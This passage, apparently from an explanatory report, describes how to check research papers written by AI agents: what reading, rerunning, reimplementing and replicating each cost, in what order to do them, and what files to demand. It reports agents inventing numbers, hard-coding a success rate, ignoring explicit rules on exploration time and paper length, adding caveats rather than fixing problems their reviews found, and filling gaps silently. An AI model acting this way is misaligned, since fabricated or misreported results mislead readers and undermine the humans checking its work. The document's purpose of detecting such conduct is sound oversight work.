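| Reading the code | $10 | None | 2 hours | $210 |
| Rerun | $2 (m) | $50 | 1 hour | $152 |
| Reimplementation | $10 (m) | $50 | 5 hours | $560 |
| Conceptual replication | $20 | $100 | 10 hours | $1,120 |

The $50 for computing would pay for about five runs at ReproBAIT's average GPU cost. The hours are for setting up the check and judging its findings, including false alarms.

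Now suppose that the checker applies all four checks to every paper, starting with reading. Reading finds three of the ten invented numbers and leaves seven. The rerun finds 80% of those seven, or 5.6. If each undetected fault would waste one person's 40-hour week, worth $4,000, the results are:

| Check, in this order | Extra faults found | Cost for 100 papers | Cost per extra fault | Net value |
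|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 36.2 | $21,000 | $580 | $123,800 |
| Rerun | 5.6 | $15,200 | $2,700 | $7,200 |
| Reimplementation | 9.9 | $56,000 | $5,700 | −$16,400 |
| Conceptual replication | 12.4 | $112,000 | $9,000 | −$62,400 |

Under these assumptions, the checker should read and rerun the code of all 100 papers and keep the other two checks for papers that matter more. If an error would waste a week for ten people instead of one, the harm is $40,000 and all four checks are worth the money, though about ten of the 74 faults would remain after them.

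The cost per extra fault is more useful than the net value, because it doesn't depend on the assumed harm. It does depend on the other assumptions, and some of them could change the order:

- If more than about 41 of the 100 papers contained invented numbers, instead of ten, the rerun would find faults more cheaply than reading and should come first.
- If 30 papers or more had a flawed design or a narrow result, instead of 20, conceptual replication would be better value than reimplementation. This is quite possible. About 45% of the social-science claims that Tyner and colleagues tested failed on new data, although failures in another field, on papers by people, are only a rough guide.
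- If repeating the training cost $5,000 per paper, the rerun would cost about $91,000 per extra fault, and the checker should drop it or rerun only the evaluation. The cost of reading would stay the same.
- If agents could do all the work that the budget gives to people, reimplementation would overtake the rerun, at about $470 per extra fault against $930. The rerun would then come third and find only 2.8 extra faults, at about $1,860 each.

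A person's time accounts for $500 of the $560 reimplementation budget, so cheaper models save little until people can trust them to judge disagreements too.

The calculation probably overstates how likely the later checks are to find a fault, because it treats the checks as independent. A discrepancy that a careful reader overlooked may be harder than average for a reimplementer to notice too.

### The order, and when to depart from it

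A sensible routine for a batch of papers is:

1. Have somebody extract the method and empty the results tables before anyone circulates the code. This takes little time and keeps an isolated reimplementation possible.
2. Recompute the metrics from the saved predictions, then compare the code with the paper.
3. Rerun the code for papers that pass. Send the others back to their author, since there is no point in reproducing a number that needs correcting.
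4. Reimplement the method if an error would be expensive, or if other people will rely on the written description.
5. Test the claim in a new experiment if anyone intends to use it beyond the original data.

Someone working alone who plans to reimplement a paper's method needs to do so before opening the code. The order matters less with agents, because a session that has never seen the repository can reimplement the method at any stage.

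The rerun is the easiest step to skip, because automatic records can sometimes tie the reported numbers to the supplied code with less work. If software outside the agent's control logged the original run, including the exact code version and the output files, a rerun adds little except a test with new seeds. A rerun is also unnecessary if reading the code shows that a script contains a typed-in success rate. If a provider has withdrawn the experiment's model, the checker can record "blocked" straight away.

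Reimplementing only the central component makes sense if the claim depends on one short part and the rest is standard. For the text classifier, somebody could have written new data preparation and a new metric from the paper and connected them to the supplied training code. This would have exposed the missing long texts without any new training code. Whoever writes the new part must not see the old one, so somebody else has to describe the file formats. Any fault in the reused code can still affect the result.

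A small reimplementation may also be easier to get right. In Kohler and colleagues' study, runs in which the agent wrote more code tended to get lower grades, though the correlation was weak (about −0.25) and difficult papers may need more code. The agents reproduced tables of descriptive statistics, such as averages and numbers of observations, more accurately than tables of results. The descriptive tables are a good place to start, because a wrong count reveals hidden preprocessing before anyone fits a model.

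A scaled-down run is enough to show whether the code works, whether the agent carried out the described steps, or whether a very large effect appears at all. It is most informative when the paper reports a result at the smaller size, because the checker can compare the two numbers. It can't confirm a claim about large models or long training, and the verdict on the full-size number remains "blocked".

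A smaller test also gives a noisier estimate of the gain. If exactly one of the two versions of the text classifier is correct on 15% of the texts, the standard error of the gain with 2,000 texts is about √(0.15/2,000), or 0.9 percentage points. With 200 texts it is 2.7 points, which is larger than the 2.1-point gain the checker wants to confirm.

### What to require of the agent in advance

An AI scientist can record many details with almost no effort while it works, but a checker may need hours to reconstruct them. Wang and colleagues measured part of the benefit of recording them. They had agents turn each paper's repository into a package containing repaired code, instructions for rebuilding the environment, a launch script for each experiment, and a guide to the settings and repairs. Other agents then tried to reproduce 1,029 results in fresh sessions, from either the original repository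 or the package.

With the package, the average success rate rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, and API spending fell by 19.7%. The gap between the best and worst of the four models shrank from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9, so a checker with a good package may be able to use a cheaper model. Removing any component lowered the success rate, and removing the code or the environment lowered it most.

The savings don't include the cost of building the package. If building it costs as much as one reproduction from the original repository, it takes about five reproductions to recover that cost. An AI scientist should be able to build the package more cheaply, because it has already set up the environment and run the experiments.

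The agents that built these packages corrected faults in the code, and where the code conflicted with the paper, they followed the paper and flagged the conflict. These repairs help someone who wants to use the method, but they may have removed evidence of a discrepancy, so a checker needs the version that produced the reported numbers. The agent should deliver that original code unchanged, along with the repaired version and a list of changes.

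Whoever commissions the work can ask for the following:

| Requirement | What it makes cheaper |
|---|---|
| For each reported number, the exact command, script, code version and output file | Tracing claims during a rerun or a reading |
| Exact library versions and a container that builds from an empty machine | Setting up the rerun |
| Raw data, and the number of records after every filter | Finding hidden preprocessing |
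| Individual predictions, with a short notebook that computes the metric | Checking the metric in minutes |
| Trained models and saved responses from remote models | Rerunning the evaluation without repeating the training |
| A list of choices that the paper leaves out, with the reasons for them | Reading the code, and tracing a mismatch after a reimplementation |
| A description of the method without results, and empty results tables | Isolating the reimplementer |
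| A small version of the main experiment with its expected result | Testing whether the code works |
| Automatic logs of every run, including its duration and cost | Finding discarded runs and estimating the cost of a rerun |
| The conditions under which the claim should hold | Designing a conceptual replication |

The agent should withhold the list of choices until the reimplementer has finished, since the list would reveal the gaps that the reimplementation is meant to find. An independent checker should also compare the description of the method with the paper, because an agent that knows the code may fill gaps in the text without saying so. A detailed format helps. When Kohler and colleagues replaced their structured extracts with ordinary prose for ten papers, grades fell by about a third of a step, although repeated runs of the same agent varied by as much.

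Software should test the delivery and reject it if a file is missing or a launch script fails, because putting these requirements in the agent's instructions isn't enough. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to obtain automated reviews, and how long the paper could be. Wang and colleagues used a program to check each stage's required files before the next stage began, and tested the finished package from a clean start.

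Any reviews that the agent obtained of its own work are also worth requesting. In the same experiment, the automated reviews raised many of the problems that the original authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. These reviews already exist when the paper arrives, so reading them takes only a few minutes and can help the checker decide where to look first.
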